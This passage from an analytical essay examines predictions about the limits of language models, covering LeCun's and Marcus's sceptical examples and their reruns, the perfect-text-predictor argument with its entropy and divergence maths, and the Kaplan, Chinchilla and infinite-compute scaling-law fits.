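A model trained on the transcript of LeCun's interview could answer his example from memory, because the interview explains what happens to the object. A better test would use new objects and surfaces, such as a sleeping cat on a rug that someone drags across the floor.

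LeCun's argument also had a weak premise, because a text can provide evidence for a rule without stating it. He may have been right that few texts state the rule about the table, since people rarely write down what everyone knows. But stories describe someone bumping into a table and spilling the wine, or a waiter carrying glasses across the room on a tray and setting them down in front of guests. A model predicting the next word in thousands of such passages will do better if it has learned that objects travel with whatever they rest on.

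LeCun offered the table as an example to support his broader claim that text alone cannot make a machine intelligent. The example no longer supports that claim, but none of this refutes it.

### Marcus's examples and the reruns

Marcus had been collecting errors of this kind since GPT-2. In a January 2020 essay, he gave GPT-2 the openings of simple sentences and published its completions. When the prompt described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, the model gave the total as five. It completed "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". It predicted that a person who drank hydrochloric acid by the bottle would "get sick of it fast".

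Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment on an idea he traced to John Locke, that a mind can start out blank and learn everything from experience. GPT-2 had received what he called "every advantage in the world", including huge amounts of data and compute, and its knowledge was still superficial and unreliable. He concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches, though he didn't say that no future model could answer the questions he gave GPT-2. He inferred a general limit from a real model's failure, so his argument depended on GPT-2 having enough data and compute for its failure to be evidence of that limit. GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters, appeared a few months later.

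In August 2020 Davis and Marcus published a similar article about GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. GPT-3 added "You are now dead" to one of their stories, in which the narrator had absentmindedly poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drunk it.

The blogger Scott Alexander reran many of these prompts in 2022 on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. This time, the model's answers were that there were three trophies, that the person from Hamburg spoke German, and that the acid would probably be fatal. Alexander also tried a similar question alongside each of Marcus's to check whether OpenAI had added the answers to Marcus's questions by hand, and found no sign that it had.

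Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had retested only the failures. A model's answers vary between runs, so some prompts that failed once will succeed on a second try even if the model hasn't changed. If it gets every prompt right half the time, about half of the failures will become successes when retested. Such a test can detect improvement, but it can't show whether the model now fails prompts it used to get right. Davis and Marcus therefore reran nearly their whole set, including the prompts that GPT-3 had answered correctly in 2020.

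| Prompts | Model | Right | Doubtful or flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 that GPT-2 had failed (Astral Codex Ten) | GPT-3, 2022 version | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 that GPT-3 had failed (Astral Codex Ten) | GPT-3, 2022 version | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Full set, 157 tests (Davis and Marcus) | GPT-3, 2020 version | 71 (45%) | 16 (10%) | 70 (45%) |
| Full set, 80 tests (Davis and Marcus) | GPT-3, 2022 version | 40 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 32 (40%) |

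On the full set, the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%. Some answers got worse. In 2020 the model had correctly worked out that if six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven frogs, but in 2022 it said five. (The 2020 total is larger because Davis and Marcus had then run almost every prompt at two settings.)

The rerun is better evidence than Alexander's selection, but it is not good evidence that the model had stopped improving. If the tests were independent, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 18. The grading was also strict. One error made a whole continuation a failure, even if it came after several good paragraphs. In one story, Tessa adopts her friend Grace's dog because Katie, who lives with Grace, is allergic to it. The model handled this well until its last sentence, in which the dog and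 Katie became best friends, and Davis and Marcus marked it as a failure. They acknowledged that the new version gave far fewer bizarre answers and made subtler mistakes, which the totals don't reflect.

The graders also disagreed about nearly identical outputs. One prompt describes a lawyer whose suit is stained and who decides to wear a bathing suit to court. Alexander got almost the same reply as Davis and Marcus, and both replies began by saying that this would not normally be appropriate. Alexander gave his half credit, but Davis and Marcus failed theirs, partly because it went on to suggest that a court might allow a bathing suit in very hot weather.

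It is sometimes unclear whether a prompt tests reasoning. GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus had wanted "English", since Trenton is in New Jersey. Alexander replied that Americans who grew up speaking English don't usually announce it, so a writer who mentions a fluent language probably means another one. The prompt called for a likely continuation, and "Spanish" was one. When Alexander instead asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered "English". This rewording did not inflate his score, because he scored the nine prompts in their original wording and reported the new versions separately.

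The reruns also do not show that size alone fixed the errors, although Alexander's title, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, implies that it did. Davis and Marcus used a version, text-davinci-002, that OpenAI had given extra training in following instructions, so some of the improvement may have come from that training.

According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-4 later solved the problems that Marcus had found in GPT-3. By 2025 Marcus himself was finding fewer simple errors. In *GPT-5 Overdue Overhyped and Underwhelming*, he reports that he tried OpenAI's new model for about an hour. It got several of the first questions right and did badly only when he turned to images.

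Alexander concluded that Marcus might still be right that people have some kind of intelligence these models lack, but that his examples were not evidence of it, because each new model corrected the errors within a year or two. He compared the situation to ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, which would greet a user again if the user said "Hello" in the middle of a long conversation. A programmer could easily fix that, but ELIZA would still not be intelligent. The corrections do show, however, that errors like these were a poor guide to what the next model would get wrong.

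### What Marcus and LeCun predict now

Marcus doesn't think the corrections matter much. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, written more than three years after his first experiments with GPT-2, he accepted that OpenAI had fixed many individual mistakes. He still blamed the remaining ones on the lack of a world model, an internal representation of how things change over time. He saw this lack as the central flaw in language models and said his view had not changed since 2019.

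In 2022 Marcus turned it into a forecast by offering Alexander a bet about GPT-4, which had not yet been released. He bet that he and Davis would find "lots of examples of failures" in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and GPT-4 had basically the same design as GPT-3 but more data. The offer appears in Scene Wiki's *GPT-4*, a collection of passages from Alexander's blog. It is a real forecast because it sets a deadline and names a model, but it is a cautious one, because Marcus could win by finding enough mistakes even if the model had improved enormously. Even Aschenbrenner, who admires GPT-4, calls it "somewhat uneven" and says there were tasks it couldn't do.

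In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, Marcus says he has argued for the theory behind the bet since 1998. It holds that neural networks, the family of systems that includes language models, can generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. The theory is falsifiable, and researchers can test it on small networks whose training data they control. It is much harder to test on a commercial model whose developer keeps the data secret. If the model fails, a supporter of the theory can say that the question lay outside the training data, and if it succeeds, that something similar must have been inside. To avoid this, the tester has to establish what was in the training data before looking at the model's answer.

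LeCun's position has also become more general. When he returned to Fridman's podcast in 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). That is about 50 times the text used to train a large language model, which he put at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, or 170,000 years of reading for a person. But most of what reaches the eye is repetitive, so a byte of vision may teach far less than a byte of text. This argument also differs from the one about the table, because unlimited text could make up for a shortage of data but not for facts that never appear in text.

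By May 2025 LeCun was dismissing the larger hope, saying in an interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* that researchers would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). A language model that reached human level through scaling alone would refute his claim. But developers now add other methods as they scale up their models, so LeCun could credit those methods with any success.

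LeCun explained his reasons most fully in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, in which he describes three limitations of language models. The first is that they predict every detail of their input. This works for text, where a model can assign a probability to each possible word, but not for video, where nobody can list all the possible next frames. He wants systems that discard the unpredictable details and make predictions about a simplified description of the scene, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The second is that a pure language model has no world model for predicting the results of its actions and searching for a good plan. He acknowledges that some newer systems do search, by generating many candidate answers and picking the best, but he no longer counts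 them as pure language models.

The third limitation is the closest to the claim about the table. Developers train their models on good answers to common questions, but LeCun says "there's always a long tail of other questions and prompts" that this training missed, where the model may produce nonsense. In 2022 he named a fact that no text-trained model would learn, but in 2026 he says only that every such model will fail at something. A single correct answer can't refute the newer claim, which would also be true of most people. To make it a useful forecast, he would have to say how often a model will fail on a given kind of question. LeCun tells Manyika he has no doubt that machines will eventually match human intelligence in every domain, so he isn't claiming a permanent limit on machines in general.

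He attaches no date to any of the three limitations. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* gives a dated forecast second-hand, reporting his belief that language models will be largely obsolete within five years, except for narrow purposes. That forecast is about which systems people will use. It could come true even if language models could by then do everything he had said they couldn't, because something better might have replaced them.

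Aschenbrenner treats the record of such predictions as a reason never to bet against deep learning, the method of training large neural networks. His list is one-sided because it includes only sceptical predictions that he thinks failed. At least one of them did not clearly fail. In 2021 the researchers who released MATH, a set of competition problems, reported that GPT-3 solved about 5% of them. They wrote that simply increasing budgets and model sizes would be an impractical way to get strong results "if scaling trends continue", and that new algorithms would probably be needed. Within a year Google's Minerva had the best score, about 50%. But Minerva had been trained further on mathematical text, and it answered each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, so its score doesn't show that size alone was enough.

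A better example on the list is a bet by the economist Bryan Caplan. In January 2023, after GPT-3.5 got a D on his midterm exam, Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. He named the test, the pass mark and the deadline, and he graded the exam himself. GPT-4 got an A about two months later.

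## The perfect text predictor and the view that the limit shows what scaling must produce

Unlike Marcus and LeCun, who argued from what text leaves out, people who expected more from scaling pointed to how much it contains. Their thought experiment is the perfect text predictor, which they thought would have to understand whatever led people to write as they did.

Sutskever's 2023 remark to Patel is a short version of this argument. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he described training text to Patel as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) gave the argument to the Believer, an invented character who debates an invented Skeptic. The Believer says that predicting the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* requires understanding gene-centred evolution, and that predicting the next passage of a new short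 story requires understanding the characters' psychology. The short story is the better example, because a model could have memorised a famous book.

### The last fractions of a bit

Gwern Branwen, who had tried Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3, gave a much fuller version in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Branwen measures loss in bits per character, where one bit is the loss on a choice between two equally likely options. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a model's loss in bits is the smallest average number of bits needed to store each symbol in a compressed file from which anyone with the same model could recover the text exactly. A better predictor can therefore compress the text into a smaller file.

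Branwen describes what a model learns as its loss falls. The figures are rough.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so all 256 possible characters are equally likely |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, plurals and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
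| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Branwen's figure for people doing the same task (estimates vary) |

Most of the fall in loss comes from simple regularities, and the abilities people care about affect it very little. One of Branwen's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability loses one bit on the pronoun. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, this is only 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Rarer mistakes, such as calling someone dead ten sentences after calling them alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss.

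Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest". Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can improve only by learning the hard ones. Some of those require logic, common sense or working out what several scheming dinner guests believe about one another. Branwen compares this to a human life, in which most decisions are routine and almost everyone makes them well, but one bad decision among millions can put a person in prison.

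The comparison explains why a small improvement in loss can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that every small improvement does. The last fractions of a bit also come from predicting surnames, telephone numbers and particular writers' typing errors, and a model can lower its loss by memorising more of these. Branwen worries that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

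### A much larger internet

Patel's Skeptic accepts, for the sake of argument, that more text would help, but says there isn't enough of it. The Skeptic roughly estimates that training an AI that could write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations and about 100,000 times as much text as seems to exist.

The Believer replies that this should alarm the Skeptic. If the only obstacle is a shortage of text, then a program a few hundred lines long "would have produced a human level mind" on a planet with a much larger internet. In that case the method already works, and developers only need a substitute for the missing text.

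The Skeptic replies that GPT-4 trained on as much text as a person could take in over 20,000 years and still reasoned poorly, so two billion years' worth might not be enough either. In the Skeptic's analogy, no amount of jet fuel will get an aeroplane to the moon. Both characters extrapolate from the same model to a scenario nobody can observe, so the counterfactual does not help to decide between them. The Believer assumes that a shortage of text is the only obstacle, which the Skeptic doubts.

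It also matters what the larger internet would contain. The Believer calls most of the existing one "irrelevant e-commerce junk", and 100,000 times as many shopping pages might teach a model much less than 100,000 times as many textbooks. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as compute-efficient, while better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. A thought experiment about unlimited text is therefore incomplete without a description of the text, because two unlimited supplies could teach a model very different things.

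### Entropy and divergence

The idea of a perfect predictor can be made exact. Let $p(x\mid c)$ be the probability that token $x$ follows the context $c$ in human text, and let $q(x\mid c)$ be the probability that the model gives it. The model's expected loss in that context is the average of $-\log_2 q$, weighted by how often each token really occurs. Since $\log_2 q=\log_2 p-\log_2(p/q)$, the loss splits into two parts:

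$$-\sum_x p\log_2 q=\underbrace{-\sum_x p\log_2 p}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_x p\log_2\frac{p}{q}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

Entropy is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove. Divergence is the extra loss that comes from the model's having the wrong probabilities. It is never negative. The natural logarithm of a number $t$ is at most $t-1$, so

$$\sum_x p\ln\frac{q}{p}\le\sum_x p\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right)=\sum_x q-\sum_x p=0$$

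and divergence is this first sum with its sign reversed, converted into bits. It equals zero only if the model gives every token its true probability.

Suppose that when people write "The capital of Australia is", the next word is "Canberra" 75% of the time and "Sydney" 25% of the time. (The percentages are invented, and the right answer is Canberra.) The entropy is then

$$-0.75\log_2 0.75-0.25\log_2 0.25\approx 0.81\text{ bits}$$

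Four models could do as follows:

| Model's probability for "Canberra" | Entropy | Divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 99% | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.67 |

The model that matches what people write, including their errors, has the lowest loss. The model that is almost certain of the right answer has the highest loss of the four, because it is penalized heavily whenever someone writes "Sydney".

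For text as a whole, the expected loss is the average over all contexts, each weighted by its probability $p(c)$:

$$L=\sum_c p(c)\,\bigl(\text{entropy}_c+\text{divergence}_c\bigr)$$

At the limit, the divergence is zero in every context that can occur. The model then continues any human text with the same probabilities as human writing, so no test using only such text could distinguish the two.

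If the octopus's divergence from B were zero in every conversation the islanders might have, he would answer the message about the bear just as B would. Bender and Koller expected him to fail eventually, so they must either deny that text alone could bring the divergence to zero or fall back on Searle's position.

### What the perfect predictor need not do

The result weights each context $c$ by $p(c)$, so it guarantees little about rare contexts. Suppose one token in a billion comes from a certain kind of hard problem, and a model loses five extra bits on each of these tokens. Its average loss rises by only 0.000000005 bits, so a model can be extremely close to the limit and still be very bad at something rare. A context that never occurs has zero weight, so even a model exactly at the limit could respond to it in any way.

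Which contexts occur depends on what "human text" means. If it means the text that exists, a perfect predictor could store it. The argument needs a wider population, everything people might have written, with existing text as a sample. Nobody can observe that population, so nobody knows its exact probabilities. Anyone who calls a model perfect also has to say which people it would predict, and in which circumstances.

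A perfect predictor also doesn't have to produce true statements. It can often distinguish careful writers from careless ones, and would assign a far higher probability to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia in a geography textbook than in a hurried forum post. But when the writer is likely to be wrong, the best prediction is the mistake. Suppose a model had somehow worked out a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Given the words "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", it should still predict what people write after them today, such as "not yet known" or an advertisement for vitamins. Adding a heading from a medical journal of 2050 wouldn't help, because text written under such a heading today is fiction.

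This objection applies to treating a perfect predictor as an oracle, but not to Sutskever's claim about understanding, because a model might need to know the right answer to predict who will get it wrong. Developers can train a model further to follow instructions and give correct answers, but it then no longer has the lowest possible loss on human text, so the result about the limit no longer applies to it.

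A more serious problem for the optimists is that unlimited resources make understanding less necessary. With endless samples of text and endless storage, a program could count how often each token follows each context. For passages up to any fixed length, these frequencies would converge to the true probabilities, and the divergence would shrink to zero. The program would be a huge table, and few people would say it understood anything.

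Branwen's explanation of why models learn general rules depends on the models being finite. A small network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, but it can't memorise every sum on the internet. As the data grow, using the general method takes less space than memorising. On this account, a model of limited size needs understanding to predict far more text than it can store. The argument is more convincing for a finite model with very low loss than for the unlimited one that people usually imagine.

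Patel's Skeptic doubts even the finite version, arguing that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and that learning the finished theory would not have made him more intelligent. In a language model, the training process finds the compact description of the data, and the model is the result. The model may contain a lot of understanding and still be poor at gaining more.

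### How fast the gap closes

A limit can be real and also irrelevant, if nobody will ever get near it. The blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, separated the enthusiasts' case into four claims:

1. Developers can keep reducing loss just by adding compute and data.
2. Loss could continue to fall all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
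4. Loss falls fast enough for each feasible increase in scale to make models noticeably smarter.

nost's examples for the third claim are writing a textbook on an advanced branch of geometry and playing every part in a discussion among the world's leading economists. Anyone who can't do these things would lose some bits when predicting the text. nost accepts the first three claims and rejects the fourth.

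The first three could all be true whether a model needed ten times the resources to become noticeably smarter or 10¹⁰⁰ times. In another of nost's scenarios, models gain most of the abilities that matter only when their loss is already very close to the entropy. Two models could then differ enormously in ability while their losses were too close to distinguish with an ordinary test set. Branwen's own examples make this a reasonable worry, since the mistakes that matter most to a reader add so few bits to the loss.

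Branwen had similar doubts, and called the reasoning from perfect prediction "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction". Theorists already knew of algorithms that would solve every problem on a computer larger than the universe, and text prediction might have been just as impractical, or have needed more text than exists. Branwen was persuaded by how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, which was evidence for the fourth claim.

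nost thought the evidence weaker than it looked. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. A larger model may also do better on a prompt partly because it is better at guessing what the tester wants. These are good reasons to distrust a comparison between two models, but nost went on to predict that larger language models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That was wrong. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), one of OpenAI's later models has produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. The distinction between the third and fourth claims is still sound, and later measurements show why it matters.

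In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of loss on test text from its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). A fall of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second. The limit was the same throughout, so someone who knew only about the limit could not have predicted either rate.

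The differences in loss are also small. overfeed.news lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that made the mathematical discoveries. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that these figures use natural logarithms. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the model that made the discoveries. Few people would guess from those percentages alone what the latter model could do.

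Loss alone also doesn't determine ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. Most of that improvement came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program rewards good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after learning to predict text but capability scores of 127 and 149.

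Recent progress is mixed evidence about the perfect predictor. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after it has learned to predict text, which supports the optimists' belief that better prediction brings more ability. But o3 shows that a model can also gain ability without predicting human text any better, so some of the progress since GPT-3 did not come from better text prediction.

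### A ceiling or a date

People who use the argument can reply that they never meant to predict when anything would happen. In the 2023 interview, Patel suggested to Sutskever that next-token prediction might never surpass human performance. Sutskever disagreed, saying that a good enough model could predict how a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would behave, even if no such person existed. When Patel asked how long it would be until AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people at all kinds of tasks), Sutskever hesitated to give a number. He also thought it quite likely that the eventual system would not be a pure text predictor.

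This is a fair reply to the complaint that the argument gives no date. It is less clear that it removes the ceiling. The mathematics concerns text that people write or might write, which includes nothing by Sutskever's imaginary sage. To predict what the sage would write, a model must extend what it learned about ordinary people to someone outside the distribution. It might succeed, but zero divergence on human text would not guarantee that.

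However, the thought experiment is enough on its own to refute a lower ceiling, the view that a text predictor can be no better than the average writer of its training text. A perfect predictor has to match the economist, the geometer and the novelist, and nobody can do the work of all three. It also has a harder task than any one of them. Scientists already know their result when they write a paper, whereas the predictor must give that result the right probability from the description of the experiment.

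But the absence of a ceiling is not a forecast. In its pure form, the argument is that a model with zero divergence would have certain abilities. No one can tell whether a model has reached zero divergence, because a test measures only the total loss, which is entropy plus divergence. A loss of 0.9 bits might be 0.8 of entropy and 0.1 of divergence, or 0.89 and 0.01. If a model with very low loss lacks one of the predicted abilities, a defender can say that its divergence is not yet zero, and can repeat this for every later model.

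The argument becomes a forecast when someone specifies how much ability to expect at a given loss, amount of compute or date. Branwen didn't do this in 2020. In an imaginary dialogue, Branwen answered "I don't know" when asked what larger models would learn, and didn't know of anyone who did. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying in 2026 that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

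Pachocki came closer to making a falsifiable forecast. Quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. He would be wrong if models in that range could do nothing important that earlier ones could not, but people could argue afterwards about whether a new ability was transformative. The range also applies only to OpenAI's measurements. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss on each token.

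Patel thought it "pretty clear" that a model at the irreducible loss, the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, could automate most mental work. But he doubted that developers would get anywhere near it unless models could learn from data they had generated themselves. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, that will count against his forecast, but he could still hold his claim about a model at the irreducible loss.

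## The view that only measured trends are forecasts

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin split the expectation that bigger models will be better into two hypotheses. The weak scaling hypothesis holds that a model's loss on held-out text falls as a power law in the compute used to train it. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that only the weak hypothesis is falsifiable.

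In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If each tenfold increase in compute has cut the loss by 11%, the next one should too. If the loss levelled off instead, as many sceptics have expected, the weak hypothesis would be false.

The strong hypothesis has no such test. Its supporters call an ability "emergent" if it appears sharply and nobody could easily have predicted when it would. Since unpredictability is part of the definition, they can't say which ability to expect at which scale. If a larger model shows no new abilities, they can still expect them from an even larger one.

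Rushing and Gomez-Lavin admit that the weak hypothesis is uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss only as a sign of ability. The usual argument linking the two is the one behind the perfect text predictor, that a model can predict unseen text well only by modelling whatever produced it. There is some evidence for this in small cases. For example, researchers trained a model on moves from the board game Othello and found that it had formed a representation of the board, which influenced the moves it chose. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say that little work has examined whether models in general become simpler, in the relevant sense, as they predict better.

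Observations can test claims about loss, but the claims people argue over are about ability. Whether measured trends can do better than thought experiments depends on how well the trends in loss hold up and whether anyone can predict a specific ability from loss or compute.

### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted one formula for each resource, on the assumption that the other resources are plentiful:

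$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\quad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\quad L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

$L$ is the loss in natural logarithms, $N$ is the number of parameters (excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions), and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $C$ is compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each). Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute because the exponent for compute is so small.

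When Rushing and Gomez-Lavin explain why the weak hypothesis is falsifiable, they put the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, but all three fitted exponents are below that range. Taken literally, their version of the hypothesis was already false of language models when they wrote it. They probably meant to summarise results from several fields, including vision and audio, and elsewhere in the paper they give the lower end as 0.07. Loss still follows a power law, so the mistake does little harm to their argument. It does show how easily an exact claim can be wrong, and nobody could have caught the error if they had said only that loss falls as compute grows.

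A more serious defect is that all three formulas let the loss fall to zero. $L(N)$ does so as $N$ grows without limit, but even a perfect predictor's loss can't fall below the entropy of text. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends bending, but recognized that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss". A formula can therefore be accurate over a huge range of real models and false about an unlimited one.

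They also worked out that their laws would have to fail well before zero. A model that is too large for its dataset overfits, which means that it learns quirks of the training text that don't recur elsewhere. To prevent this, the dataset has to grow in proportion to $N^{0.74}$. The best model size for a given budget grows as $C^{0.73}$, so the data needed grows as

$$\left(C^{0.73}\right)^{0.74}\approx C^{0.54}$$

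But according to the same laws, the data used in compute-efficient training grows only in proportion to $C^{0.27}$. With a large enough budget, the law for compute predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows, so they can't both be right.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two laws intersect at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, with a model of about 10¹² parameters, about 10¹² tokens and a loss of about 1.7. They warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They also conjectured that this might be the point at which a model has extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the entropy of text.

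The point where the laws would collide corresponds to 8.6 × 10²³ operations, less than three times what GPT-3 took. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so developers had probably gone far beyond that point by 2023, and their models kept getting better. They avoided the contradiction by changing how they trained models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended too little data for large models, and that data and parameters should grow at about the same rate. The prediction that the laws could not all continue was correct, but the suggestion that models would have nothing more to learn from text at that point now looks wrong.

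### Irreducible loss

The DeepMind researchers, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, used a formula with a floor:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. If both resources are unlimited, these two terms vanish and the formula gives $E$, the irreducible loss. A model of unlimited size trained on a fixed dataset would have a higher loss of $E+B/D^{b}$.

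Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Their constants were $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $a=0.34$, $B=410.7$ and $b=0.28$, so the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of

$$1.69+\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}}\approx1.69+0.083+0.163\approx1.94$$

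In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered them from a published graph. The original constants fit these points badly, and the published margins of error were far too narrow. They calculated that margins so small would have required over 600,000 training runs, when the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500. Their own fit gave $E=1.8172$, $A=482.01$, $a=0.3478$, $B=2085.43$ and $b=0.3658$.

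| | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, $E$ | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss for this model | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with ten times the parameters and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The refit changed the prediction for a model of Chinchilla's size by less than 0.04, but it changed the irreducible loss by almost 0.13. It leaves much less room for improvement, since Chinchilla is 0.25 above the irreducible loss with the original constants and 0.16 above it with the new ones.

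The estimated limit is less stable because all the measured models are far from it. Over the measured range, a low loss floor with a slowly shrinking data term looks almost the same as a higher floor with a quickly shrinking one. Both sets of constants therefore give nearly the same loss for the next model, but they give different losses for unlimited data.

Observations can show that an estimate of $E$ is too high, because no model should have a loss below the floor. In the table, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.814 for a model with ten times the parameters and tokens, which takes a hundred times the compute. That is just below the refit's floor of 1.817. If someone trained that model on the same kind of text and measured a loss of 1.80, the refit's floor would be wrong. No single measurement could show that a floor is too low, because a larger model might always get closer to it.

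The value 1.69 is close to the 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues conjectured for the entropy of text, but the match is not independent confirmation. The two teams used different collections of text and different tokenizers, and loss per token depends on both.

### A different limit for each recipe

The formula also assumes a fixed training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training with limited data and unlimited compute, because each year the text on the web grows by about 3% while the compute developers use for training grows fourfold. They fixed the dataset at 200 million tokens, tiny by modern standards, and asked how low the loss could go.

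The usual approach of repeating the data and enlarging the model soon stopped working. With too many repetitions, the models overfitted and the loss rose, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss from this method was 3.75.

Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages a model from memorising. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With this change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, and they fitted a curve to it:

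$$L(N)=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. According to the curve, an infinitely large model trained this way on this dataset would have a loss of 3.43.

Next they trained several models separately and averaged their outputs, a technique called ensembling. The ensembles had an even lower limit, and combining larger models with larger ensembles lowered it further.

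| Training method, all with the same 200 million tokens | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Repeat the data and enlarge the model | 3.75 (best measured) |
| Add much stronger weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 (fitted limit) |
| Average unlimited models of 300 million parameters each | 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for large ensembles (fitted limits) |
| Average unlimited models, each of unlimited size | 3.17 (fitted limit) |

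Kim and colleagues estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach 3.17. Every row of the table used the same data, and the last three had unlimited compute. So the question of what a model could learn from this text with unlimited compute has no single answer unless we specify how the model learns.

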